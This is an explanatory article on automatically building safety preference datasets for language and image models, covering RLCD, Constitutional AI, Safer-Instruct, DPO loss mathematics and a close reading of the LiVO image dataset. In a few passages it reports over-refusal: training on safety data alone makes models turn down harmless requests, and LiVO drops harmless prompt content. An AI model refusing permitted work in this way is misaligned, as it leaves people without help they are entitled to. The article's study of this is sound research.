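# Building safety preference datasets automatically with language models and vision-language models

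## What a safety preference pair is and how models came to write them

A safety preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train an AI model away from harmful output. Each entry holds a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input, one marked as better (preferred or chosen) and the other as worse (dispreferred or rejected). In the typical safety pair, the better output follows a value principle, a short plain-language rule such as "Nudity content is inappropriate", and the worse output breaks it. People wrote and labelled the early datasets, but since 2022 models have taken over much of the work. Language models write prompts, image generators make pictures, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and answer in text, often pick the better output.

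A developer could also collect only good outputs and train the model to imitate them, or ask people to score each output on a scale. Comparisons became popular largely because they are easy to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one to two seconds long. In some domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them. A contractor needed three to five seconds per choice, and a simulated robot learned from about an hour of feedback to do a backflip, which most people can recognise but few could demonstrate or define in code. For text, too, relative judgements of two answers are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

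### The parts of a sample

*Embedding an Ethical Mind* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) defines a sample for an image generator as four items: a prompt, an aligned image, a violating image and a value principle. In one sample, the prompt is "A portrait of a man as a zombie" and the principle is "Horror content is inappropriate", so the aligned image is a portrait without horror and the violating image is a portrait with it. Both images should still show what the prompt asks for, which is hard to do for a zombie without horror.

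Many datasets do not store a principle with each sample. Instead, the principle is in the instructions to the annotator, the person or model that labels the data. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) stores a question, an image, a chosen response and a rejected response. An automatic safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen responses and 42.23% of the rejected ones as unsafe. The labels therefore mark which response is better, without guaranteeing that the chosen one follows the principle or that the rejected one violates it.

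The contents of a pair depend on the model being trained. A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt, so its pair is two images. A VLM produces text, so its pair is usually two answers to the same question about the same image. This affects how hard the data is to make. A VLM can decline a harmful request in a sentence, and that sentence can serve as the aligned example. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has to produce an image, so the dataset builder must decide what a harmless picture for a harmful prompt looks like. Some models now output both text and images, and either sort of pair could in principle serve for them. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) list several of these unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*.

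### What a pipeline has to decide

The inputs can come from people, a model or the web. They need to be likely to draw out some harmful answers, because harmless answers alone provide no useful contrast.

A pipeline can produce the two responses in a pair by sampling one model twice, taking answers from different models, giving one model two opposed instructions, or editing a good output into a bad one. The violating response is often harder to produce, since a model with strong safety training tends to refuse to write it.

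Each pair then needs a label for which response is better. Most pipelines also filter the pairs, which amounts to a second round of labelling, and discard some of them, such as those with no clear winner or those in which the supposedly aligned response is also harmful.

The choice of labeller matters most for the rest of this subject. A label by judgement comes from a person or model that inspected the finished outputs. A label by construction follows from how somebody made the example, without anyone inspecting the result. The phrase "label by construction" goes back to *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which gave one language model two versions of each prompt. The versions could differ by as little as one word, such as describing the assistant's turn as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. The answer to the "harmless" version automatically became the preferred half of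 the pair.

Yang and colleagues argue that opposed prompts make the labels less noisy. In the method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constitutional AI*, a model answers the same prompt twice and a second model picks the better answer. Both answers come from the same distribution, so they are often about equally good or bad. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone, and both answers help. The judging model preferred one with probability 0.577 against 0.422. That margin was at the 60th percentile for the dataset, so about 60% of the labels rested on a smaller margin. Opposed prompts make the two answers differ more, but the resulting pairs are further from the borderline, where correctly labelled examples would be most useful for training a classifier.

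The experiments partly support this. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the preference data, human raters scored the by-construction method 5.62 on harmlessness and the by-judgement method 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 4.71 and 4.29. Labels by judgement improve as the judge does, and today's judges are far stronger than either of these models.

The same study provides a rough check on whether the rejected answers are useful. At the smaller size, a baseline that imitated only the "harmless" answers scored almost the same on harmlessness as the method that used both halves of each pair (4.49 against 4.51), but much lower on helpfulness prompts (3.27 against 5.73). The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers. Still, the harmlessness result gives little support to the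 idea that a model must see bad answers to avoid them.

Both kinds of label also appear in work on image generators unrelated to safety. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025), a language model alters a correct caption until it describes a visibly different image, and the altered caption becomes the worse half by construction. The label holds only if the original caption was accurate, which the method assumes. *OSPO* (2025) labels by judgement. A multimodal model breaks each prompt into yes/no questions and answers them for the finished images. An image's score is the average of p(yes) minus p(no), and these scores guide which pairs enter the training set.

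Labels by construction and labels from a judge fail differently. When a generator is told to write a harmful response but writes a harmless one, the label by construction is wrong and nobody notices. A judge would probably catch that case, but a judge that consistently misreads one type of response will make the same mistake across thousands of pairs.

### How training uses a pair

Older methods first train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an output, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, goes straight from pairs to the finished model. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

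$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

with

$$\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \rho_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.
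- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage.
- $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are log-ratios, since a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Each measures how far training has moved one output. A log-ratio of +2 means the model now gives that output about 7.4 times its old probability, and −1 means about 0.37 times.
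- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probability is enough to satisfy the loss.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which turns the scaled difference between the two log-ratios into a probability that the preferred output wins.

The reward model drops out for an algebraic reason. The older objective is to maximise reward while staying close to the reference model, and its best solution is known exactly: the reference probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

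$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation. But the standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the loss above. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this shortcut makes training much simpler to implement and more stable.

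If a pair has a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function maps 0.3 to 0.574, so the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.55. If an annotator had swapped the labels, the margin would be −0.3, the probability 0.426 and the loss about 0.85. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.69 whichever output is labeled as chosen.

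That gap looks harmless enough. The trouble shows up in the gradient, the direction and size of the change that each pair makes to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two $\beta$-scaled log-ratios. The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the pair against its label. This is sensible when the label is correct, because pairs the model already ranks correctly get little weight. But if the label is swapped, the pair's weight grows as the model learns the principle from other pairs and increasingly favors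 the output that the label wrongly rejects.

| Log-ratios of the truly better and truly worse output | Loss, label right | Loss, label swapped | Weight, label right | Weight, label swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 and −1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| +20 and −10 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the last row, a swapped pair has about twenty times the weight of a correct one. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, at random, among pairs that the model treats alike. The effects of the correct and swapped pairs then cancel at a margin of log 9, about 2.2, and learning stalls there. A large model can get past that point by memorising individual swapped pairs, but this means learning their errors.

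Before DPO, Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for persistent label noise in their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. With this term, the predicted probability of any choice never falls below 5%, and a wrong label has less effect on training once the model is confident of the right answer. The DPO loss given above has no such term.

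### The version for image generators

DPO requires the probability of an output. A language model computes this word by word, but most current image generators are diffusion models, for which the probability is very hard to compute. To train a diffusion model, a known amount of random noise is added to a picture, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy picture and the prompt. The distance between the true noise and the estimate is the denoising error. A low error roughly means that the picture is likely under the model for that prompt, so DPO can use the error in place of the negative log-probability.

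Write $E_\theta(x, p)$ for the error of the network in training on image $x$ with prompt $p$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x, p)$ for that of the frozen reference network. In the form that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give in *AlignGuard*, with $x^+$ the preferred image and $x^-$ the dispreferred one, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(E_\theta(x^+,p) - E_{\text{ref}}(x^+,p)) - (E_\theta(x^-,p) - E_{\text{ref}}(x^-,p))\big]\Big)$$

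The extra minus sign is needed because a low error corresponds to a high probability. If training has cut the error on the preferred image by 0.02 and raised it on the dispreferred image by 0.01, the square bracket equals −0.03 and the margin is +0.03$\beta$. The outer function is unchanged, so a swapped pair of images gains weight just as a swapped pair of answers does.

Images bring an extra risk because the loss falls when the network gets worse at denoising the violating image, even though most of that image is harmless content, such as a face, a street or the lighting. Wang and colleagues warn that optimizing this term can make the model forget harmless content along with the harmful, and they replaced the plain loss with one that limits the term's influence.

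### From human labels to automatic ones

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic was still paying crowdworkers for its safety comparisons. The workers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each step. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two collections. For helpfulness, the workers chose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which let them make the conversation as harmful as they could. The company discarded comparisons in which the worker reported the weakest available preference. The researchers later believed that steering the harmlessness conversations toward harm had made it difficult to train one model to be both helpful and harmless.

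Constitutional AI, published that December, replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's. A language model already trained to be helpful first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewrites. The new model then produced two answers to each provocative prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received both answers as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The relative probabilities the feedback model gave to options (A) and (B) became the label.

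This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the mixture and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, since DPO did not yet exist. Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than models trained on the older human harmlessness labels. However, the test somewhat favoured the new method because workers were told to prefer a reasoned reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older labels did not have that instruction and had probably favoured evasive replies.

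In that work, probabilities such as 0.7 worked much better as labels than a hard 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 every time. The researchers got better behaviour by clamping them to between 40% and 60%; without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses. Clamping also limits the effect of any single wrong label, because a preference model fitted to a target of 0.6 is trained towards a score difference of only about 0.4 between the two answers.

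Constitutional AI still needed provocative prompts, and people wrote 42,496 of them. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023; conference version 2024) automated prompt writing by working backwards from responses. Shi, Chen and Zhao trained the language model LLaMA on reversed ChatGPT conversations, so that it took an answer and produced a request that might have led to it. They then gave it harmful text that people had written, taken from a hate-speech corpus, Reddit and Twitter. The model generated a request for each text, and the text became the rejected response in the pair. Using existing text meant they didn't need a model to write harmful examples, which safety-trained models refuse to do.

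The researchers tried two options for the chosen half, an answer from GPT-4 or the fixed sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". GPT-4 also discarded requests that were safe to answer, then reviewed its own answers and dropped the bad ones. The label therefore came from how each pair was built, and GPT-4's judgement was used to remove failures. Of 22,217 candidates, 10,254 survived, with the yield ranging from 65% for hate speech to 28% for self-harm. One of the researchers checked 200 samples by hand and found that 96% were valid in every part.

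Shi, Chen and Zhao then used DPO to train Alpaca, a small open model, on 9,000 pairs. Only half were safety pairs, because training on safety data alone leads to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. In the other half, the chosen output was a normal helpful answer and the rejected one was a response taken from the safety data, usually a refusal. GPT-4 was the evaluator (the person or model that scores the trained model afterwards). It rated 39.6% of responses safe before training, 85.9% after training with GPT-4's answers as the chosen outputs in the safety pairs, and 95.0% after training with the fixed sentence instead. Beaver, an Alpaca model trained on human-annotated safety data, reached 69.9%.

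The lead over Beaver is weaker than it looks, because a third of the test questions came from Safer-Instruct's own held-out data, where Beaver scored only 25.7%. On the other two thirds, Beaver averaged 92.0% and the model trained on GPT-4's answers averaged 92.4%. The win for the fixed sentence should also be interpreted cautiously, because an evaluator that counts only safe responses gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The researchers found no loss in general conversation, but that is not the same as testing harmless requests that look harmful.

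GPT-4 responded safely to only 59.7% of the Safer-Instruct test requests, although as a filter it had flagged the same kind of request as unsafe to answer. It judged these requests better than it answered them, which is probably part of why its answers worked less well than a canned apology as the chosen response in a preference pair.

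## From a written principle to pairs of images: the LiVO dataset

A language model can respond with a canned apology, but an image generator needs an aligned picture. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published a largely automatic way to make pairs of aligned and violating images, and a training method called LiVO (Lightweight Value Optimization). The dataset has 86,030 samples.

The LiVO dataset uses only five principles. Two require gender equality and racial equality, and their labels depend on which groups Stable Diffusion shows too often or too rarely. The other three produce ordinary safety pairs. They prohibit nudity, bloody scenes and horror, which the researchers group as toxic content.

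### From a crawled prompt to thirty pairs

Wang and colleagues turned each concept into a prompt and then generated images. For the equality principles, they had ChatGPT list careers and descriptive words, and put each one into a fixed template such as "A photo of a doctor". For toxic content, they crawled prompts from the web to get closer to real use. Each concept has exactly one prompt, so the paper's count of 2,837 concepts is the sum of 1,432 training prompts and 1,405 test prompts.

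One of the crawled horror prompts is "life-like zombie gamer with headphones at a PC". Stable Diffusion generates 30 violating images from this prompt. A researcher then deletes the toxic words by hand. The paper doesn't print the edited prompt, but deleting "zombie" would leave "life-like gamer with headphones at a PC". Stable Diffusion generates 30 aligned images from the edited prompt, this time with a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not show. Each of the 30 pairs is labeled with the principle "Horror content is inappropriate".

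The negative-prompt method comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). At each denoising step, an image generator normally estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference to move the picture towards the prompt. A negative prompt reverses this process to move the picture away from unwanted content. Deleting the toxic words would not be enough by itself, because *Safe Latent Diffusion* shows that Stable Diffusion sometimes produces inappropriate images from prompts that mention nothing inappropriate.

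The body of the LiVO paper describes this second step as image editing, but according to the appendix, the aligned image is a new picture generated from a different prompt. The gamer's face, the room and the lighting can therefore change along with the horror. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, object to prompt-edited pairs for this reason. They argue that replacing "nude woman" with "woman" changes the whole picture, so the two images differ in quality and faithfulness to the prompt as well as in safety. They do not discuss LiVO, but their objection applies to it.

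Ruan and colleagues build their own pairs from the harmful image. GPT-4 writes a safe version of the prompt, and the image generator SDXL uses it to rework the harmful image instead of starting from random noise, so the new image keeps the background, composition and style. They made 8,265 pairs this way. These pairs isolate the harm better, although reworking an image always risks keeping some of the harmful content.

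LiVO labels each image in its toxicity pairs according to the prompt that produced it, and no language model or VLM judges the finished pairs. In building the training data, ChatGPT is used only for the equality concepts, Stable Diffusion makes all the images, and a person edits the prompts. The paper is also inconsistent about the labelling. The body text defines a dispreferred image as one that contains toxic information, which suggests that the images were inspected, but the appendix says the researchers generated images from the crawled prompts and labelled all of them dispreferred.

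The paper's evaluation gives a rough idea of how often that label is wrong. For the test set, ChatGPT wrote variations on the crawled training prompts. The researchers generated images from these variations with unmodified Stable Diffusion and had a VLM check them. It detected nudity in 91.4% of the images for nudity prompts, blood in 64.3% for blood prompts and horror in 77.4% for horror prompts. If the training prompts produce this content at the same rates, about 5,900 of the 27,120 violating images (22%) lack the content they are meant to show. For blood, the share would be over a third. The VLM makes mistakes and ChatGPT may have softened some prompts, so the true figure could be quite different. When a violating image lacks the intended content, both images in the pair may be harmless, but training still steers the model away from one of them. The error rate for the aligned images can't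 be estimated even roughly.

### What 904 prompts cover

| Principle | Training prompts | Images | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 331 | 19,860 | 9,930 |
| Blood | 296 | 17,660 | 8,880 |
| Horror | 277 | 16,620 | 8,310 |
| Gender and racial equality | 528 | 104,900 | 58,910 |
| All | 1,432 | 159,040 | 86,030 |

The image count for blood is 100 short of two images per pair, which is probably a slip.

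More than two thirds of the samples concern equality. The 27,120 toxicity pairs come from 904 prompts with 30 pairs each, so the dataset is much less varied than its size suggests. The 30 violating images for each prompt differ only in the random noise from which Stable Diffusion started. This variation helps keep the model from relying on one particular face or background, but it can't add a kind of horror, such as a plague hospital, that none of the 277 horror prompts mentions.

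Two of the paper's results suggest that the method needs fewer than thirty pairs per prompt. LiVO trained on a fifth of the data still beat most of the methods in the paper's comparison. With the full dataset, toxicity stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps of eight samples each, or 24,000 samples. About 7,600 of those would be toxicity pairs, or roughly eight per prompt.

Neither result shows that fewer prompts would be enough. If the researchers drew the fifth of the pairs at random, it contained about six pairs for a typical prompt and still covered almost every prompt. To measure the effect of prompt diversity, they would have had to remove whole prompts or spread the same number of pairs over more prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that the limited coverage may make the method look better than it would be in practice.

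The principles are also coarse. The paper's discussion of its limits gives two examples: a bikini is normal on a beach but out of place at a formal occasion, and a picture of a soldier resisting an invasion may be violent but still legitimate. The principle "Nudity content is inappropriate" doesn't define what counts as nudity or when it is acceptable, so in this dataset the boundary depends on the crawled prompts and the deleted words.

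### The value encoder and the retriever

Wang and colleagues found that adding a principle to the prompt of unmodified Stable Diffusion increased the content the principle was meant to prevent. The share of images with horror rose from 77.4% to 93.9%, and the share with blood from 64.3% to 74.4%. Stable Diffusion's small text encoder, which turns a prompt into the numbers that guide the image, apparently captures the word "horror" but little of the meaning of "is inappropriate".

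LiVO therefore adds a second text encoder, the value encoder, which takes the principle and the prompt together. LiVO appends this encoder's output to that of the ordinary encoder, and the image network uses both. The value encoder begins as a copy of the ordinary one and has 123 million parameters. Everything else in Stable Diffusion stays frozen, so a developer can switch the value encoder off and get the original model back. Training takes about 3.6 hours on one A100 GPU. Before training, the extra encoder makes almost no difference, and 77.5% of images still contain horror, so the later improvement comes from training on the pairs.

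The researchers present this as control through natural-language instructions, but the evidence for that is thin. With only five principles in the training data, the value encoder could reach the same results by linking each sentence to a fixed response, without using its meaning. The paper tests careers and descriptive words that were absent from training, but not a new principle or a rewording of an old one.

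When the model is in use, a component called the value retriever selects the principle. It first compares the prompt with a list of keywords for each kind of toxic content, and a match determines the principle. If nothing matches, it uses ChatGPT to determine whether the prompt involves people and, if so, which equality principle applies. If the prompt doesn't involve people, no principle applies and the original model runs unchanged. This leaves most harmless prompts unaffected, much like avoiding over-refusal in a language model.

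The retriever looks nearly perfect in the paper's test. With it, 12.3% of the images for nudity prompts, 1.7% for blood and 1.6% for horror were toxic, compared with 12.3%, 1.5% and 1.0% when the researchers supplied the right principle themselves. But the test was easy. All four nudity prompts that the paper prints from the test set begin with the words "Nudity body", and all four horror prompts mention a zombie. A keyword list would miss the prompts described in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which name nothing harmful but still yield harmful images, and the fallback to ChatGPT only covers equality. The retriever also returns one principle at a time, so a prompt for a zombie dripping with blood gets protection against either horror or blood, but not both. Wang and colleagues list support for several principles at once as future work.

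### A loss that stops

LiVO trains the value encoder with a loss in two parts, one for each image. With the same symbols as in the DPO loss for image generators ($E$ for the denoising error, $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the aligned and violating images), and the principle $v$ as an extra input to the model in training, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma_1 + \beta\,[E_\theta(x^+,p,v) - E_{\text{ref}}(x^+,p)]\big) + \max\big(0,\ \gamma_2 + \alpha\,[E_{\text{ref}}(x^-,p) - E_\theta(x^-,p,v)]\big)$$

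The first part shrinks as the model gets better at denoising the aligned image, and the second shrinks as it gets worse at denoising the violating one. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are margins that determine when each part reaches zero. The paper uses $\gamma_1 = 1$ with $\beta = 1000$, and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$ with $\alpha = 500$, so each part reaches zero once its error has moved by 0.001 in the right direction. Suppose the error on the aligned image has fallen by 0.0004 and the error on the violating image has risen by 0.002. The first part is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the aligned image still affects training. The second would be negative, so the maximum sets it to zero, and the violating image has no effect on training until the rise in its error drops below 0.001.

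Wang and colleagues derive this from DPO. If $m$ is the scaled difference between the two log-ratios, the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, a curve that always lies above the line $-m/2$. They train on the line instead of the curve, substitute denoising errors for log-probabilities and give the two images separate weights. Unlike the curve, the line never levels off, so without the margins the model could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by getting worse at denoising violating images.

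In an experiment without the margins, the share of toxic images was very low, at 1.5% for nudity, 4.7% for blood and 1.4% for horror, but the model also mostly stopped producing what the prompts described. Its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 29.8 to 7.8.

The margins don't correct for bad labels and may increase their effect. A correctly labelled pair drops out of the loss once both errors have moved by 0.001. If an image labelled as aligned contains gore, it conflicts with what the model learns from the other pairs, so its error is less likely to fall far enough, and until it does, the pair keeps its full weight. Mislabelled pairs would then make up a growing share of the pairs still active late in training.

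The researchers also trained the value encoder with what they call DPO. They found that this badly damaged image quality, which they attribute to the model forgetting harmless content. The CLIP score on toxicity prompts fell to 20.4, compared with 24.1 for LiVO, and on equality prompts it fell from 21.2 to 16.7. For one prompt, a photo of a medical assistant, the model kept producing much the same picture of a group of Indian women.

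This is weaker evidence against DPO than it seems, because the baseline was not the version usually used for image generators, which subtracts one denoising error from another. Wang and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the ratio of the errors, as if the error were a probability, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. With that formula, if a model cuts the error on the aligned image by 10% and raises it on the violating image by 10%, the margin is only 0.10. The pair's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so the loss barely levels off and the model keeps forgetting. The researchers point out that the scales don't match and give this as a reason for designing a new loss. They cite the standard version but did not compare LiVO with it.

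Other results support the suspicion that the formula was at fault. When the researchers kept the formula but gave the violating image a quarter of the aligned image's weight, the CLIP score was 25.8, better than LiVO's, although 39.4% of the images for nudity prompts were still toxic. When Liu and colleagues trained the same version of Stable Diffusion with the subtracting form of DPO, the CLIP score fell only from 33.5 to 32.3. They measured it on different prompts, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable.

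### Toxic images before and after

The toxicity test used 817 prompts and up to 50 images for each. The figures below come from the 2024 paper and are for Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of images that a VLM classified as toxic.

| Method | Nudity | Blood | Horror | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unmodified | 91.4 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 29.8 |
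| Value encoder trained on aligned images only | 68.0 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 26.2 |
| Value encoder trained with the DPO variant | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 20.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 4.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| LiVO | 12.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 24.1 |

LiVO removes most of the toxic content, and on blood and horror it does better than the other methods in the table. But its lead over the strongest of them is small. Averaged over all the test prompts, 4.4% of LiVO's images were toxic, compared with 4.7% for both the DPO variant and Concept Ablation, an older method that fine-tunes part of the image network to forget a named concept. Concept Ablation needed a separate model for each kind of content, but the three models took only 0.6 hours in total to train. LiVO's advantage is that one small add-on covers all three kinds of content and the equality principles.

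The value encoder is least effective on nudity. The researchers also counted how often at least one of five images for a prompt was toxic, which is closer to what a user would experience. This happened for 32.8% of nudity prompts, 5.8% of blood prompts and 3.8% of horror prompts. If the 12.3% of nudity images that were toxic had been spread randomly across the prompts, about 48% of nudity prompts would have produced at least one. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain prompts that repeatedly produce toxic images despite the value encoder, while other prompts almost never do.

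The second row of the table helps show whether training needs rejected examples, a question left open by the experiments on text, where rejected answers seemed to add little to harmlessness. Training the same value encoder on the aligned images alone achieved most of the improvement on blood and horror. It barely helped on nudity, where adding the violating images lowered the share from 68.0% to 12.3%. One possible reason is that the model doesn't distinguish well between people's bodies in the aligned and violating images until it trains on both. Another is that some of the supposedly aligned images contain nudity, in which case training on them would teach the model to produce it. Checking a few hundred of the aligned images would provide strong evidence for one explanation or the other, but the paper reports no such check.

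All these percentages depend on the classifier, LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave it each image and asked whether it contained nudity, blood or horror content, "which is generally considered inappropriate", allowing only yes or no as an answer. They describe its performance as relatively good but report no accuracy figure. Testing it on ordinary photographs would not be enough, because its accuracy on them may not carry over to AI-generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024), which tests image safety classifiers on 10,000 human-labelled images, found that generated images tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones. LiVO does have one advantage over many later datasets, which is that LLaVA had no part in labelling the training pairs, so the value encoder could not learn LLaVA's particular errors from them.

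The test prompts are a bigger problem. For the equality principles, the researchers tested entirely new concepts. For toxicity, ChatGPT produced the test prompts by varying the training prompts, keeping them different but "not too far" from the originals. A fall from 77.4% to 1.0% on horror therefore shows that the value encoder handles new wordings of scenes like those it trained on. It is little evidence about horror in general, and none about deliberate attempts to get around the safeguard. Liu and colleagues tested their method on two prompt sets from other research groups as well as on their own, and LiVO needs a similar test.

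The drop in CLIP score, from 29.8 to 24.1, is hard to interpret. Part of it is intended, because a picture that leaves out the zombie described in the prompt will match the prompt less well. But LiVO also leaves out some harmless content. One test prompt asks for a still from a zombie movie, with a "zombie in 1st plane, close up", where "1st plane" evidently means the foreground. LiVO produced pictures of aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues defend this as reasonable, since zombies and planes are the only objects in the prompt and the zombies had to be removed. A user who wanted a film still would probably disagree. A close-up of an unhurt actor in a moody setting would have followed the principle and met most of the request.

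Five human experts also rated a selection of images. They judged all of unmodified Stable Diffusion's images toxic, compared with 11.7% of Concept Ablation's and 1.25% of LiVO's. They also scored how well the images kept the meaning of the prompt, giving Stable Diffusion 83.7 out of 100, LiVO 77.3 and Concept Ablation 20.7. LiVO and Concept Ablation have almost the same CLIP score, so the CLIP score doesn't appear to reflect a difference that is obvious to people. If so, LiVO loses less of the prompt's meaning than the CLIP figures imply.

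The human evaluation is small, though, and the paper doesn't report how many images it used or how the researchers chose them. The toxicity percentages are consistent with as few as 240 judgements per method, for example five raters each judging 48 images. The experts rated all the Stable Diffusion images they saw as toxic, while the LLaVA classifier rated 77% toxic over the whole test set, so either the experts were much stricter or the sample favoured the worst prompts. The scores for meaning may not be fully comparable either, because LiVO also handles the equality prompts and Concept Ablation does not. The evaluation does confirm that LiVO's low toxicity score is not just an artefact of using LLaVA as the classifier.

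The dataset and code are public on GitHub, but later teams made their own pairs. The main benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in December 2024 covers three older safety methods but not LiVO. Ruan and colleagues also omit LiVO from their comparison of safety datasets for image generators, and the only earlier collection of image pairs they include is Liu and colleagues'. Both newer datasets cover seven categories of harm, compared with three in LiVO, and both use a language model to write the safe version of the prompt, which Wang and colleagues did by hand.

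## Labelling single images for gender and racial equality

Only a set of images can violate a gender or racial equality principle, for example a set in which 95 out of 100 doctors are men. A single picture of a male doctor doesn't, because some doctors are men, whereas a single picture of a zombie can break a rule against horror. Preference training needs a better and a worse image in every pair, so Wang and colleagues had to find a way to label single images for equality. The two equality principles account for about 68% of LiVO's samples (58,910 of 86,030).

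### The 1/N rule

The 528 equality prompts cover 284 careers, 148 positive words such as "successful" and 96 negative words such as "dishonest". The researchers made two sets of images for each prompt. Stable Diffusion produced the first set from the plain prompt, such as "A photo of a doctor". CLIP, the image-and-text model behind the CLIP score, then sorted these images by gender and race. A group is labelled preferred if it makes up less than 1/N of the set, where N is the number of groups, and dispreferred otherwise. The threshold is 50% for two genders and 20% for five races.

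The second set supplies the training images. Its prompts name the group, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor", so that every group appears equally often. Each prompt has about 100 of these images per principle. Each image takes the label of the group named in its prompt. CLIP's classification of other images determines whether that label is "better" or "worse".

The shares in this example are invented:

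| Group of doctors | Share of the first set | Threshold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 50% | Dispreferred |
| Women | 20% | 50% | Preferred |
| White | 58% | 20% | Dispreferred |
| Asian | 21% | 20% | Dispreferred |
| Black | 10% | 20% | Preferred |
| Indian | 7% | 20% | Preferred |
| Latino | 4% | 20% | Preferred |

A picture of a Black male doctor is therefore preferred under racial equality and dispreferred under gender equality, and the reverse is true of a picture of a White female doctor. The value encoder can in theory handle these opposite labels, because it receives the principle along with the prompt. But LiVO's retriever selects only one principle per prompt, so LiVO corrects a prompt for a picture of a doctor for either gender or race, but not both.

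A small change in CLIP's classifications could reverse the label for Asian doctors. If CLIP had put two fewer of 100 images in that group, its share would be 19%, and all 20 or so training images of Asian doctors would switch from dispreferred to preferred. Chance alone could cause a difference this large. The paper doesn't give the size of the first set, but if it had 100 images, a group with a true share of 24% would fall below 20% about one time in seven.

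The rule also doesn't account for the size of the imbalance. In the example, Asian doctors are one point above the threshold and White doctors are 38 points above it, yet both groups get the same label. This probably affects many prompts. Each preferred image appears in exactly one sample, so the paper's totals imply that a typical prompt had about three of the five races below 20% and two to reject.

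### Which groups, and how well CLIP recognises them

The dataset has only two genders and five races. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real categories are more diverse and ambiguous, and say they simplified them because of the cost of a larger dataset. The list of groups affects the labels as well as the coverage. Adding a sixth race would lower the threshold from 20% to 16.7%, so a group with an 18% share would change from preferred to dispreferred without any change to the images.

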